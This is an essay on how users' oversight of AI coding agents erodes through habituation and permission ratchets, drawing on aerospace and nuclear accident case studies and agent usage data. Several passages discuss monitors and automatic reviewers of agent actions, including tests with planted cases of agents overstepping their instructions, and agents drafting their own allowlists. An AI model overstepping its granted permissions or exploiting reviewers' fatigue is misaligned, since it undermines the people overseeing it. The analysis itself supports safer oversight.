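The first row resembles an approval prompt, where a user can accept a small, certain loss each time or risk a larger one now and then. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, and the certain option loses 3. Twice as many students took the gamble after sampling as after reading the odds. In the last two rows, the rare event is a large win, and students who had sampled avoided the gamble. In both cases, they chose as if the rare event mattered less than its probability warranted. Across all six problems, the two groups differed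 by an average of 36 percentage points.

The main reason is that the students drew small samples. Sampling was free, yet the median student stopped after 15 draws, about seven per button. Averaged over the problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. When the rare event was bad, 92% of the students who had seen it less often than expected chose the option that contained it, compared with 50% of the other students. Hertwig and colleagues also consider a second cause, that students may have given the latest draws more weight. An agent's last bad outcome is usually not recent, so this tendency would lead people to underweight the risk further.

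For rarer events the effect of small samples is stronger. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions cause visible harm and that a user watches 20 independent actions. The probability that all 20 are harmless is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818

If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and 1,000 users each watch 20 actions, about 818 users see no harm, 165 see one harmful action and 17 see two or more. The average across all users is 1%, but no single user observes that rate, because one harmful action in 20 is already 5%. The agent appears perfect to most users and at least five times as dangerous as it is to the rest. If each user sets permissions alone, more than four fifths will do so without having seen any harm. Pooling their records would give them 20,000 actions, about 200 of them harmful, which is enough to see the rate clearly.

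The same difference in experience can lead coworkers to disagree. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents who read that figure may worry, while a doctor who also knows it has vaccinated many children and rarely seen a side effect. A security officer who reads incident statistics and a programmer who has used an agent all year differ in a similar way, and the programmer's confidence may come mostly from a small sample.

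The experiment used student gamblers in a single session and counted any probability up to 20% as "rare", a limit the researchers set somewhat arbitrarily. It does not directly show how people respond to a harm that occurs once in 10,000 actions. The arithmetic still applies to such harms, and almost nobody would encounter one in a few dozen approvals.

### Attention to reliable systems and repeated warnings

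Users can learn only from the harmful actions they notice, and good performance makes people look less closely. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. In a simulated flight task, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. They were supposed to step in when it missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over the session for others.

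After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring the engines was their only task, participants caught failures well in either condition, so the decline depended on having other work to do. People who use an agent to save time usually do have other work, so they can also miss more failures when the agent's reliability is constant.

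People respond less to a warning as they see it repeatedly, an effect called habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured brain activity and eye movements as people viewed computer warnings over five days. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly from one day to the next. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better, and a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on phones had similar results. The fall in refusals during Anthropic's coding sessions is consistent with habituation to approval prompts for agents.

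Habituation and misread near misses need different remedies. A vivid account of what almost happened may help people who feel too safe after a near miss. People who have stopped reading the prompts will not take in that account if it arrives in another prompt, so showing them fewer prompts would help more.

### Sharing data with an AI agent

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied permissions for agents directly. They recruited 205 Americans online and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and read short scenarios in which it needed data for a task such as booking a trip. For each piece of data, they could choose to share it always, share it once, refuse once or refuse always. In five of the 20 permission questions, the assistant asked for data it didn't need. The researchers counted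 these requests as mistakes, and every question included a warning that such mistakes might occur.

Participants were somewhat stricter when a request included unneeded data. The share who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%, and the share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%. Wu and colleagues conclude that people become less willing to grant permissions when an agent makes mistakes.

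That conclusion goes further than the design allows. The study compared requests that contained an error with requests that did not, but it did not test whether seeing an error made participants stricter on later requests. Part of the fall in "always share" may also be an artifact, because participants could choose it in only five questions with unneeded data, against 15 without. The rise in "never share" is more convincing, since it occurred despite the smaller number of chances. At most, the study shows that some people notice an excessive request when they see it. It does not show whether they would withdraw permissions they had already granted, which matters more for a permission loop.

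Many participants did not notice when data was unneeded, or did not mind sharing it. Only 3.0% never shared unneeded data. When participants wrongly believed that data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. Even when they judged it unnecessary, they shared it in almost 38% of cases. They were more careful with sensitive data, and withheld Social Security numbers in about 46% of cases, sometimes when the task needed them. They chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment data and 22% of financial data. The assistant was imaginary, so careless answers had no consequences, although the researchers had asked about privacy beforehand to encourage caution.

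The researchers then built a program to make such decisions for users. It gives OpenAI's o3-mini language model a person's earlier decisions and some background, such as age group and trust in AI, and adds predictions from a second model that looks for other people with similar choices. The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It was 94.4% accurate on the quarter of requests where it was most confident, but a user would have to decide the rest. Accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier decisions from the user and 77.7% with decisions from one to four tasks.

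The test data contained 5,244 decisions to share and 2,319 to refuse, so a program that approved everything would have been right 69% of the time. Without a history, the predictor was slightly less accurate than that, though it did refuse some requests. With a full history, it still approved about 15% of the requests that users had refused, or roughly 350 of the 2,319. The test also left out every answer that applied only once, which were the cases where people had asked the assistant to check with them again.

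A predictor can wrongly apply a person's choices in one area to another. One participant shared freely for smart-home, travel and health tasks but tended to refuse for social, financial and shopping ones, and the predictor was right only 49% of the time for this person. Wu and colleagues suspect that a history drawn mainly from one group of tasks led it to predict the same choice in the other. A permission loop that learns from approvals could make the same mistake with an agent's commands, and treat a long list of approved searches as a reason to approve a payment.

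Another difficulty is that the predictor aims to reproduce what a user would decide, and users in the same study often shared more than a task required. A perfect predictor would overshare too, without showing the user a prompt that might lead them to reconsider. Wu and colleagues present their system as a proof of concept, and propose that it hand uncertain cases to the user and let the user revoke earlier permissions.

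### From one person's judgment to a company's rule

In most of these experiments, one person read one scenario and made a decision. But a change to a company's rules may involve the engineer who saw the near miss, a manager who read a summary of it and a security team that saw only the monthly count. Discussion could correct one person's false reassurance or spread it. Dillon leaves to future research the question of which experience will influence the group more when some members have had resilient near misses and others vulnerable ones.

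Airline safety records give some idea of what happens in organizations. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined those of 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to Newswise, they concluded that airlines were ignoring too many of the less obvious near misses and so losing a chance to improve. Madsen said that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, and that very few of those errors lead to an accident. Georgetown University's account of the study links the problem to routine, since successful organizations settle into established practices and search less for improvements. The study was observational, so it cannot isolate causes as an experiment can, but its data come from real operations.

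Managers can influence which events people recognize as near misses. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* tested the effect of safety climate, meaning how important people think safety is to their organization. People recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety, according to Design World's *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014). For a team that runs agents, this suggests that a manager who asks each week what almost went wrong will hear about events that incident counts leave out.

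## Accident case studies: Challenger, Columbia and Davis-Besse

An organization that recognizes a near miss must still decide what to do about it. NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 to faults that its engineers had recorded for years and its managers had accepted one flight at a time. At Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, acid ate a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel while regulators regarded the plant's owner as a good performer. In each case, investigators later worked out who had relaxed which rule and on what evidence.

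### Challenger: how burned seals became acceptable

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Each was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed every joint between segments (a field joint) against the burning gas inside. The secondary ring backed up the primary one. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to reach the rings. Any burned ring was therefore a departure from the design.

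Engineers had doubts about the joint before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, pressure made it open slightly, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. An engineer at Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, recommended a redesign. His branch chief wrote in 1979 that Thiokol's position was "completely unacceptable". NASA kept the basic design and in 1980 listed the joint as a critical part with a backup.

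| Date | What engineers found | What changed, and on what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody raised it at the readiness review for the next flight |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | Tests showed that the secondary ring could lose contact as pressure rose | Marshall reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup. A headquarters official then waived the rule that required one, a week before the next launch |
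| February 1984 | Gas damaged primary rings in two joints on one flight | Headquarters accepted some erosion on future flights. Thiokol had calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, gas passed primary rings in both boosters and heated a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable", and headquarters accepted the risk |
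| April to July 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and its secondary ring lost 0.032 | Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| December 1985 to January 1986 | Thiokol was still testing possible repairs | Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, and staff marked it closed five days before Challenger's last launch |

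Thiokol's 1984 calculation left a margin of about 5% between the worst expected damage and the damage a ring had survived. It also assumed that the primary ring had sealed. In April 1985 a ring failed to seal and lost almost twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut and member of the commission, later pointed out that this made the analysis for the other joints suspect too. Mulloy replied that the leak test had missed a faulty ring because its pressure was too low, and that NASA had since raised the pressure. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. As NASA raised it in steps, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%, and the damage came to look more ordinary as it became more frequent.

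A launch constraint was supposed to block flights until engineers had fixed a problem or had good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy testified that he took it to mean presenting the latest data and checking that they lay within NASA's experience. Every damaged O-ring added to that experience, so the test became easier to pass with each flight. In effect, the constraint came to require only a discussion, and the same manager could impose and waive it.

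The record also lost information on its way to headquarters. In February 1985, Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the cold flight became a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature. The chart justified the risk partly by citing the backup ring, which NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier. In December, a Marshall director wanted old problems closed, and Thiokol's Brian Russell requested closure. He testified that he did so "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said staff then entered the closure by mistake. As a result, nobody at the review for Challenger's last flight received the usual reminder that a constraint was open.

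### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. Thiokol's engineers recommended by telephone that NASA not launch below 53°F, the coldest temperature in their flight data. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. When NASA staff asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not.

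Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation not to launch. Lund later explained to the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that the boosters were ready, but that evening its staff looked for proof that they would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Neither the launch director nor the two most senior shuttle managers heard of the engineers' objection, and nobody had invited a safety representative to the call.

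Better evidence was available in NASA's own records. The managers had compared the temperatures of flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. They had left out the undamaged flights. With those included, the field joints had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been

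(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033

or about 1 in 300. That somewhat overstates the case, because investigators chose the dividing line after seeing the data. Still, the example applies directly to agents. A list of incidents cannot show which conditions are dangerous unless someone compares it with the uneventful operations.

The joint was at about 31°F at launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. The shuttle had flown 24 times without such a loss. By the rule of three, that record could exclude only failure rates above about 12% per flight.

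### Knowing gamblers or people who followed the rules

The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission believed that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. If they knew, the obvious remedy is to replace the managers.

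Vaughan began with a similar suspicion and looked for rule violations as the sign of misconduct, according to a passage from her book quoted by the consultancy Aerossurance. She concluded instead that engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, while the procedures gradually came to allow more damage. In *System Effects*, she describes how the evidence looked to them at the time. Warnings were mixed, because a flight without damage often followed one with it. Some seemed weak because they arose in circumstances, such as record cold, that seemed unlikely to recur. Others became routine through repetition. Senior managers depended on the project's own engineers for information, so each review tended to confirm the judgment of the one below it.

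Her account explains why managers wrote down their reasons and signed their waivers, since people hiding a gamble would have had little reason to do so. It fits the engineers less well. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned his vice president in writing of a possible "loss of human life". Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a memo that October with the word "HELP!" He told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, but by his own account he did not tell the right people.

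Not everyone followed the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and Marshall did not. The evidence therefore supports Vaughan on how most of the approvals came about, but it does not rule out individual failures. Most of the changes that led to the Challenger accident had been approved, so an audit of an agent's permissions that looked only for unauthorized changes would miss much of the problem.

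### Columbia: foam as a maintenance problem

Foam kept ice from forming on the shuttle's external tank, which held extremely cold fuel. NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. On Columbia's first flight in 1981, debris damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and NASA had to replace more than 300 of them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how NASA came to accept these violations as normal.

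The largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a foam wedge where the shuttle was attached to the tank. After the first known loss there, in 1983, NASA declared an in-flight anomaly, which required staff to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. They closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, without correcting the cause of the shedding. In 1992, for the first time, NASA launched a shuttle while a foam anomaly was still open. Later that year, one office called a ramp loss an "accepted flight risk" and another decided that it was not a safety issue. By 1993 staff were describing foam damage as "in-family", meaning within the range of past experience, and they increasingly treated it as something to repair between flights.

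On 7 October 2002, during STS-112, a piece of foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off a ramp on the external tank and gouged part of a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, as the agency had done after every earlier ramp loss that it knew of. A board under the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy. The board set a deadline of 5 December, after the next launch, then moved it past the planned return of the flight after that, Columbia's STS-107.

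At the readiness review on 31 October, the tank project's manager argued that it was safe to fly because foam had never caused damage that threatened a flight in 112 flights, and nobody had changed the ramp's design. In fact, the design had changed. The flight record was also weak evidence, since 112 harmless flights only put an upper bound of 2.7% on the risk per flight, or one dangerous strike in 37 flights. He also said that the likelihood of losing foam had not changed, which, as the investigators noted, meant that a loss was just as likely as before.

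NASA's safety office added an estimate that the ramp had a 99% chance of keeping its foam. The calculation included the right-hand ramp, where no one had ever seen foam loss, and left out three known losses from the left one. It also didn't account for the many flights without usable pictures. The investigators found seven losses in 72 flights with good images, about 10%, and NASA had missed two of the seven until the investigators asked it to look again. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the next two flights was 19%, compared with 2% using the safety office's estimate.

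Managers were also concerned about the schedule. Delaying the next mission beyond early December would have kept a space station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and disrupted the schedule for a major addition to the station. The managers signed the approval. Because the October strike was classified only as an "action", the rules did not require anyone to discuss it before Columbia's launch, and it does not appear in the review documents.

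In 1988, after debris struck the shuttle Atlantis, mission control asked the crew to inspect the damage at once. Atlantis had lost a tile and may have survived only because a thick aluminum plate lay underneath. Fourteen years and many safe landings later, on 16 January 2003, foam hit Columbia's wing 81.9 seconds after liftoff. NASA treated the report as a question of repairs, and managers declined to have the crew inspect the damage or to request pictures from orbit. Columbia broke up on its return, and its seven crew members died.

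### Davis-Besse: a good rating and a late inspection

The cooling water at Davis-Besse contained boric acid. Water could seep through cracks in the tubes that passed through the reactor vessel's lid, known as the head. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, explains that the water then evaporates and leaves acid deposits behind. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure, describes a 1993 judgment that staff would notice leaks before the head suffered serious damage. It also reproduces photographs from 2000 in which deposits are plainly visible.

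Staff saw the deposits without recognizing what they meant. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an NRC inspection team later found that evidence of corrosion had existed since at least 1998. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had not properly removed the deposits and had missed several chances to identify the problem.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the NRC inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. This made the NRC less likely to discover faults, and finding fewer faults helps to preserve a good rating. NRC inspectors did know of signs of leakage and corrosion, but they did not grasp how important these were or fully pass the information on.

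The NRC also let the plant wait until planned maintenance in February 2002 to shut down and look for cracked tubes. The GAO said the risk estimate behind that decision was too low, yet still above the level the NRC generally accepted. The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of the audit did not give a balanced account of its actions. The delay lasted only months, while the corrosion had gone on for years, so the earlier failures to clean and examine the head probably mattered more.

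On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked tube found the cavity by chance. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* puts its area at 20 to 30 square inches. The cavity went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, down to a thin stainless steel lining that engineers had never designed to hold the reactor's pressure. The lining held, and the plant stayed shut for more than two years. Nothing in the plant's operating output would have distinguished a sound head from one that was nearly gone, so finding the damage required inspecting the metal.

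### Boeing: trust in place of checking

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a long, good relationship can weaken an outside check. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which applies Vaughan's theory to AI laboratories, summarizes the official findings. Boeing employees, acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration, did much of the safety analysis that the agency was supposed to oversee. Decades of mostly successful cooperation had replaced independent verification.

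During development, Boeing gave a minor flight-control program more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty readings led the program to push the nose down repeatedly on two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. Congressional investigators found that managers at the aviation agency had overruled their engineers' concerns about the certification. An agent that drafts its allowlist from its own log creates a similar dependence if the user approves the draft because earlier ones were fine.

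### Why work drifts towards danger

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation in 1997. He pictured an organization's work as moving within a space bounded by financial failure, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and workers find easier methods to keep their workload bearable. Both pressures tend to move work towards the boundary where accidents happen.

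This movement can happen without anyone choosing danger. People constantly vary how they do a job, and they keep the variations that save money or effort. They notice those savings every day, but they usually can't see the safety boundary until somebody crosses it. Backup defenses make the boundary even harder to see, because skipping one precaution has no visible effect while the others hold. Challenger's secondary O-ring and Davis-Besse's steel lining both had this effect. Rasmussen thought organizations should make the boundary visible and teach people to work near it, because campaigns for more caution only counteract constant pressures.

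For someone supervising an agent, each approval prompt takes a little effort and each delay costs a little money, so the model predicts steady pressure towards fewer prompts. It can't be used to calculate how close work is to the safety boundary or how quickly it is getting closer. It also doesn't imply that every saving is dangerous, since some precautions are useless.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and scholar of organizations, described a related process in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He called it practical drift, the slow separation of what people do locally from what the written procedures require. His case was an accident in April 1994, when two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Each unit had adapted the procedures to its own daily work, which caused little trouble as long as the units rarely depended on one another. On the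 day of the accident they did depend on one another, and each expected the others to be following the written procedures. The helicopters, for example, were using a different radio frequency and identification code from those the fighter pilots were checking.

NASA's managers left a record of waivers and classifications, but practical drift can happen without any formal change. An agent's allowlist shows when a user stopped requiring approval for a command, but not when the user stopped reading the remaining prompts.

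### Hindsight and the accidents that did not happen

Anyone who knows how these cases ended can pick out the warnings that mattered from the hundreds that did not. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the comparison with Russian roulette for this reason. A player knows that the next shot may kill, but NASA's managers made each decision separately and thought the consequences minor. The Board's argument is not independent support for Vaughan, because she wrote most of that chapter of its report, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

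Columbia's managers can argue more plausibly than Challenger's that the danger was clear only in hindsight. The investigators found no written record of growing alarm about foam, whereas Boisjoly had warned about the O-rings in writing six months before the Challenger accident.

Researchers also chose these cases because they ended badly or nearly did. Suppose that an organization tolerates 100 anomalies and two of them cause accidents. Investigators will find a tolerated anomaly behind each accident, although the other 98 did no harm. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Debris, for example, damaged the shuttle on every flight and destroyed it once. A rule that grounded the fleet after any anomaly would have ended the program in 1981.

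Accident reports also contain little about the anomalies that NASA fixed. NASA stopped flights, sometimes for months, over cracked fuel lines and other faults that could clearly destroy a shuttle. Its managers cared about safety, and they had trouble mainly with ambiguous faults that the shuttle seemed to survive. Nobody has a full count of such faults across industries, so the share that leads to disaster is unknown.

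Some of the mistakes would have been mistakes even if both shuttles had landed safely. A reviewer could have caught these at the time: leaving undamaged flights out of a comparison, calling a changed design unchanged, and treating survival as proof of a safety margin. The lessons from these mistakes transfer best to agents because they do not depend on knowing the outcome.

### Organizations that stay reliable

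In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley began studying organizations that ran hazardous operations for years with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organizations, and studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. On the carriers, even junior sailors could halt flight operations if they saw a danger, and in busy periods whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, whatever their rank.

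Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described one of the common traits as a preoccupation with failure, in which people treat small errors as signs that something larger may be wrong. They retell the story of a sailor who reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and they publicly praised the sailor the next day. The officers stopped work before anyone had shown that the tool was a danger, whereas NASA's managers had put the burden of proof on Thiokol's engineers.

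These studies are evidence that production pressure does not always override safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on similar work when it listed the characteristics of institutions that put reliability ahead of economic efficiency. But aircraft carriers have large budgets and crews who train constantly, and few teams that run AI agents have either.

The research has its own selection problem, because the researchers picked organizations with good records. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched the archives of the American nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, and found a long series of close calls. Davis-Besse, too, had a good reputation with its regulator in 2001. A low accident count is therefore not enough to identify a reliable organization. Researchers also have to check whether its people look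 for hidden faults and stop work when they find one.

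## Usage data: how agent permissions accumulate

Investigators had to use old waivers and charts to reconstruct how NASA's standards had loosened. The makers of AI agents can track a similar loosening as it happens, because their software records when users approve an action, interrupt the agent or turn off approval prompts. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which also sells the agent it studied.

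### Approvals, interruptions and long runs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, some from Claude Code and some from agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

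The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suspects that a doubling of the user base changed the mix of sessions, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The amount of autonomy in use can therefore fall even if nobody revokes a permission.

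The most experienced users in this study are also unusually heavy users. The figures on experience include only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the figures five months later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user had to average about five a day.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting 97%. The two figures may cover different users and versions of the program, so the increase isn't firm evidence of a trend.

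An attentive user would also approve most requests if nearly all of them were harmless. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has an automatic reviewer that judges requests to act outside a restricted area of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approved about 99% of such requests in OpenAI's own use. In a test with artificial cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, it blocked 90.3%. The reviewer approved a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users did, yet it caught a far larger share of planted dangers than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% in their test. The tests differed, but they show that an approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well requests are checked.

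Anthropic's better evidence of inattention is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Evidently, people do object when they read what they are shown. But users can also reject a plan as a matter of taste, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they saw a danger.

### Why experienced users approve fewer actions by hand

Anthropic describes the gradual rise in auto-approval as a steady accumulation of trust. Its own employees' sessions provide some evidence that the trust was earned. From August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and an agent can complete a task while also doing damage. Some of the rise in auto-approval may also have come from newcomers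 finding a setting they had wanted from the start, since Claude Code at the time asked for manual approval by default.

Anthropic interpreted the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users supervise differently, not necessarily less: they stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary. The reasons for interrupting only partly support this interpretation. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help. These categories show that people were steering the agent, but not how often they stopped something harmful.

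The number of interruptions per turn may also mislead, because turns differ in length. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical prompt from a novice set off about five actions and one from an expert about twelve. If new and experienced users differed by the same amount, the two interruption rates would become:

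- new users: 5% of five-action turns, or 1 interruption per 100 actions
- experienced users: 9% of twelve-action turns, or 0.75 per 100 actions

Interruptions per turn would have almost doubled while interruptions per action fell by a quarter. This is only a rough illustration, because the later study rated people's expertise in the task, not their experience with Claude Code.

Approval fatigue is another possible explanation, and some evidence for it comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects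 fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the most likely cause. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a backlog. But if the agents' code had improved, reviewers would also have approved more of it and commented on it less, while treating human code the same as before. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure code quality over time, and without that measurement the comments are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

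People who review code carefully can also approve an agent's actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who didn't. Perhaps this is because heavy users hear about more incidents, but awareness of danger did not guarantee closer checking.

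For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. This advice applies directly to tools that turn the most frequent approvals into standing rules.

The auto-approval rate could rise with experience even if no user ever changed a setting. Suppose 1,000 people start using an agent, and 200 always auto-approve while 800 never do. If 500 of the cautious users quit before their 750th session and everyone else stays, the rate rises from 20% to 40%, because 200 of the remaining 500 users auto-approve. Anthropic's chart compares sessions by how experienced the user was, so some of the increase it shows could come from cautious users leaving.

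Finally, the mix of tasks changed. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software grew from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis roughly doubled, to about 20%. Supervision varies with the task. In customers' own agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that the autonomy developers granted varied much more between people than between activities, so the changing mix of tasks is less likely to explain most of the rise.

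A company with access to its own logs could separate these explanations with data such as the following.

| Data | Result that would support an explanation |
|---|---|
| Each user's settings from the first session onwards, including users who quit | If individuals rarely change their settings, cautious users are leaving |
| Auto-approval for the same kind of task, early and late | If it doesn't rise within a task, the tasks have changed |
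| Responses to harmless test prompts that look dangerous | If refusals fall as prompts accumulate, users are tired |
| The reason for each interruption and what the agent did just before it | If many interruptions prevent harm, users are watching effectively |
| The agent's errors before and after each change of settings | If users loosen after good work and tighten after mistakes, the trust is earned |

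Only the test prompts have a published equivalent, Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Its results suggest fatigue within a session but don't show how one person's attention changes over several months. Several of the causes probably act together, since a user can have good reasons to trust an agent and also be tired of its prompts.

### The claim that models could handle more

Anthropic also concludes from its usage data that models are capable of more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. If better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped with each release, so the smooth growth suggests that users were gradually giving existing models more autonomy. As further evidence, Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could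 succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In the usage data, turns at the 99.9th percentile lasted only about 42 minutes.

Neither argument is strong enough to base permissions on. The chart of long turns shows seven-day averages, and people don't all switch to a new model on the same day, so a sudden jump could look like a gradual rise. METR's five hours is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs, as Anthropic itself notes, so there would be no gap to close if a model did five hours of human work in 42 minutes.

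The word "handle" also leaves out the consequences of failure, which matter most for permissions. An agent that completes a task half the time in a test without real consequences may be good enough when a failed attempt wastes only time, but not when it has access to a production database. Most actions are closer to the first case. Claude classified nearly a million actions sampled from customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and the low overall rate doesn't justify letting an agent perform them unsupervised.

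### How the ratchet works

Once users loosen an agent's permissions, for whatever reason, several features of the software and the work make it hard to tighten them again. For example, a programmer might want an agent to run one Python script and see a permission prompt in the middle of the job.

The resulting permission is often broader than the user needs. In OpenCode, another programming agent, replying "always allow" once creates a rule for a whole family of commands, such as `git commit *`. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found that OpenCode sets the breadth of the rule using an AI-generated list of about 130 entries. The programmer with the script may end up allowing `python3 *`, which covers any Python program.

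The script is finished by the afternoon, but the permission remains in effect until someone deletes it. A newer version of OpenCode's permission system has a stricter default, but it also stores approvals in a database so that they outlast the session.

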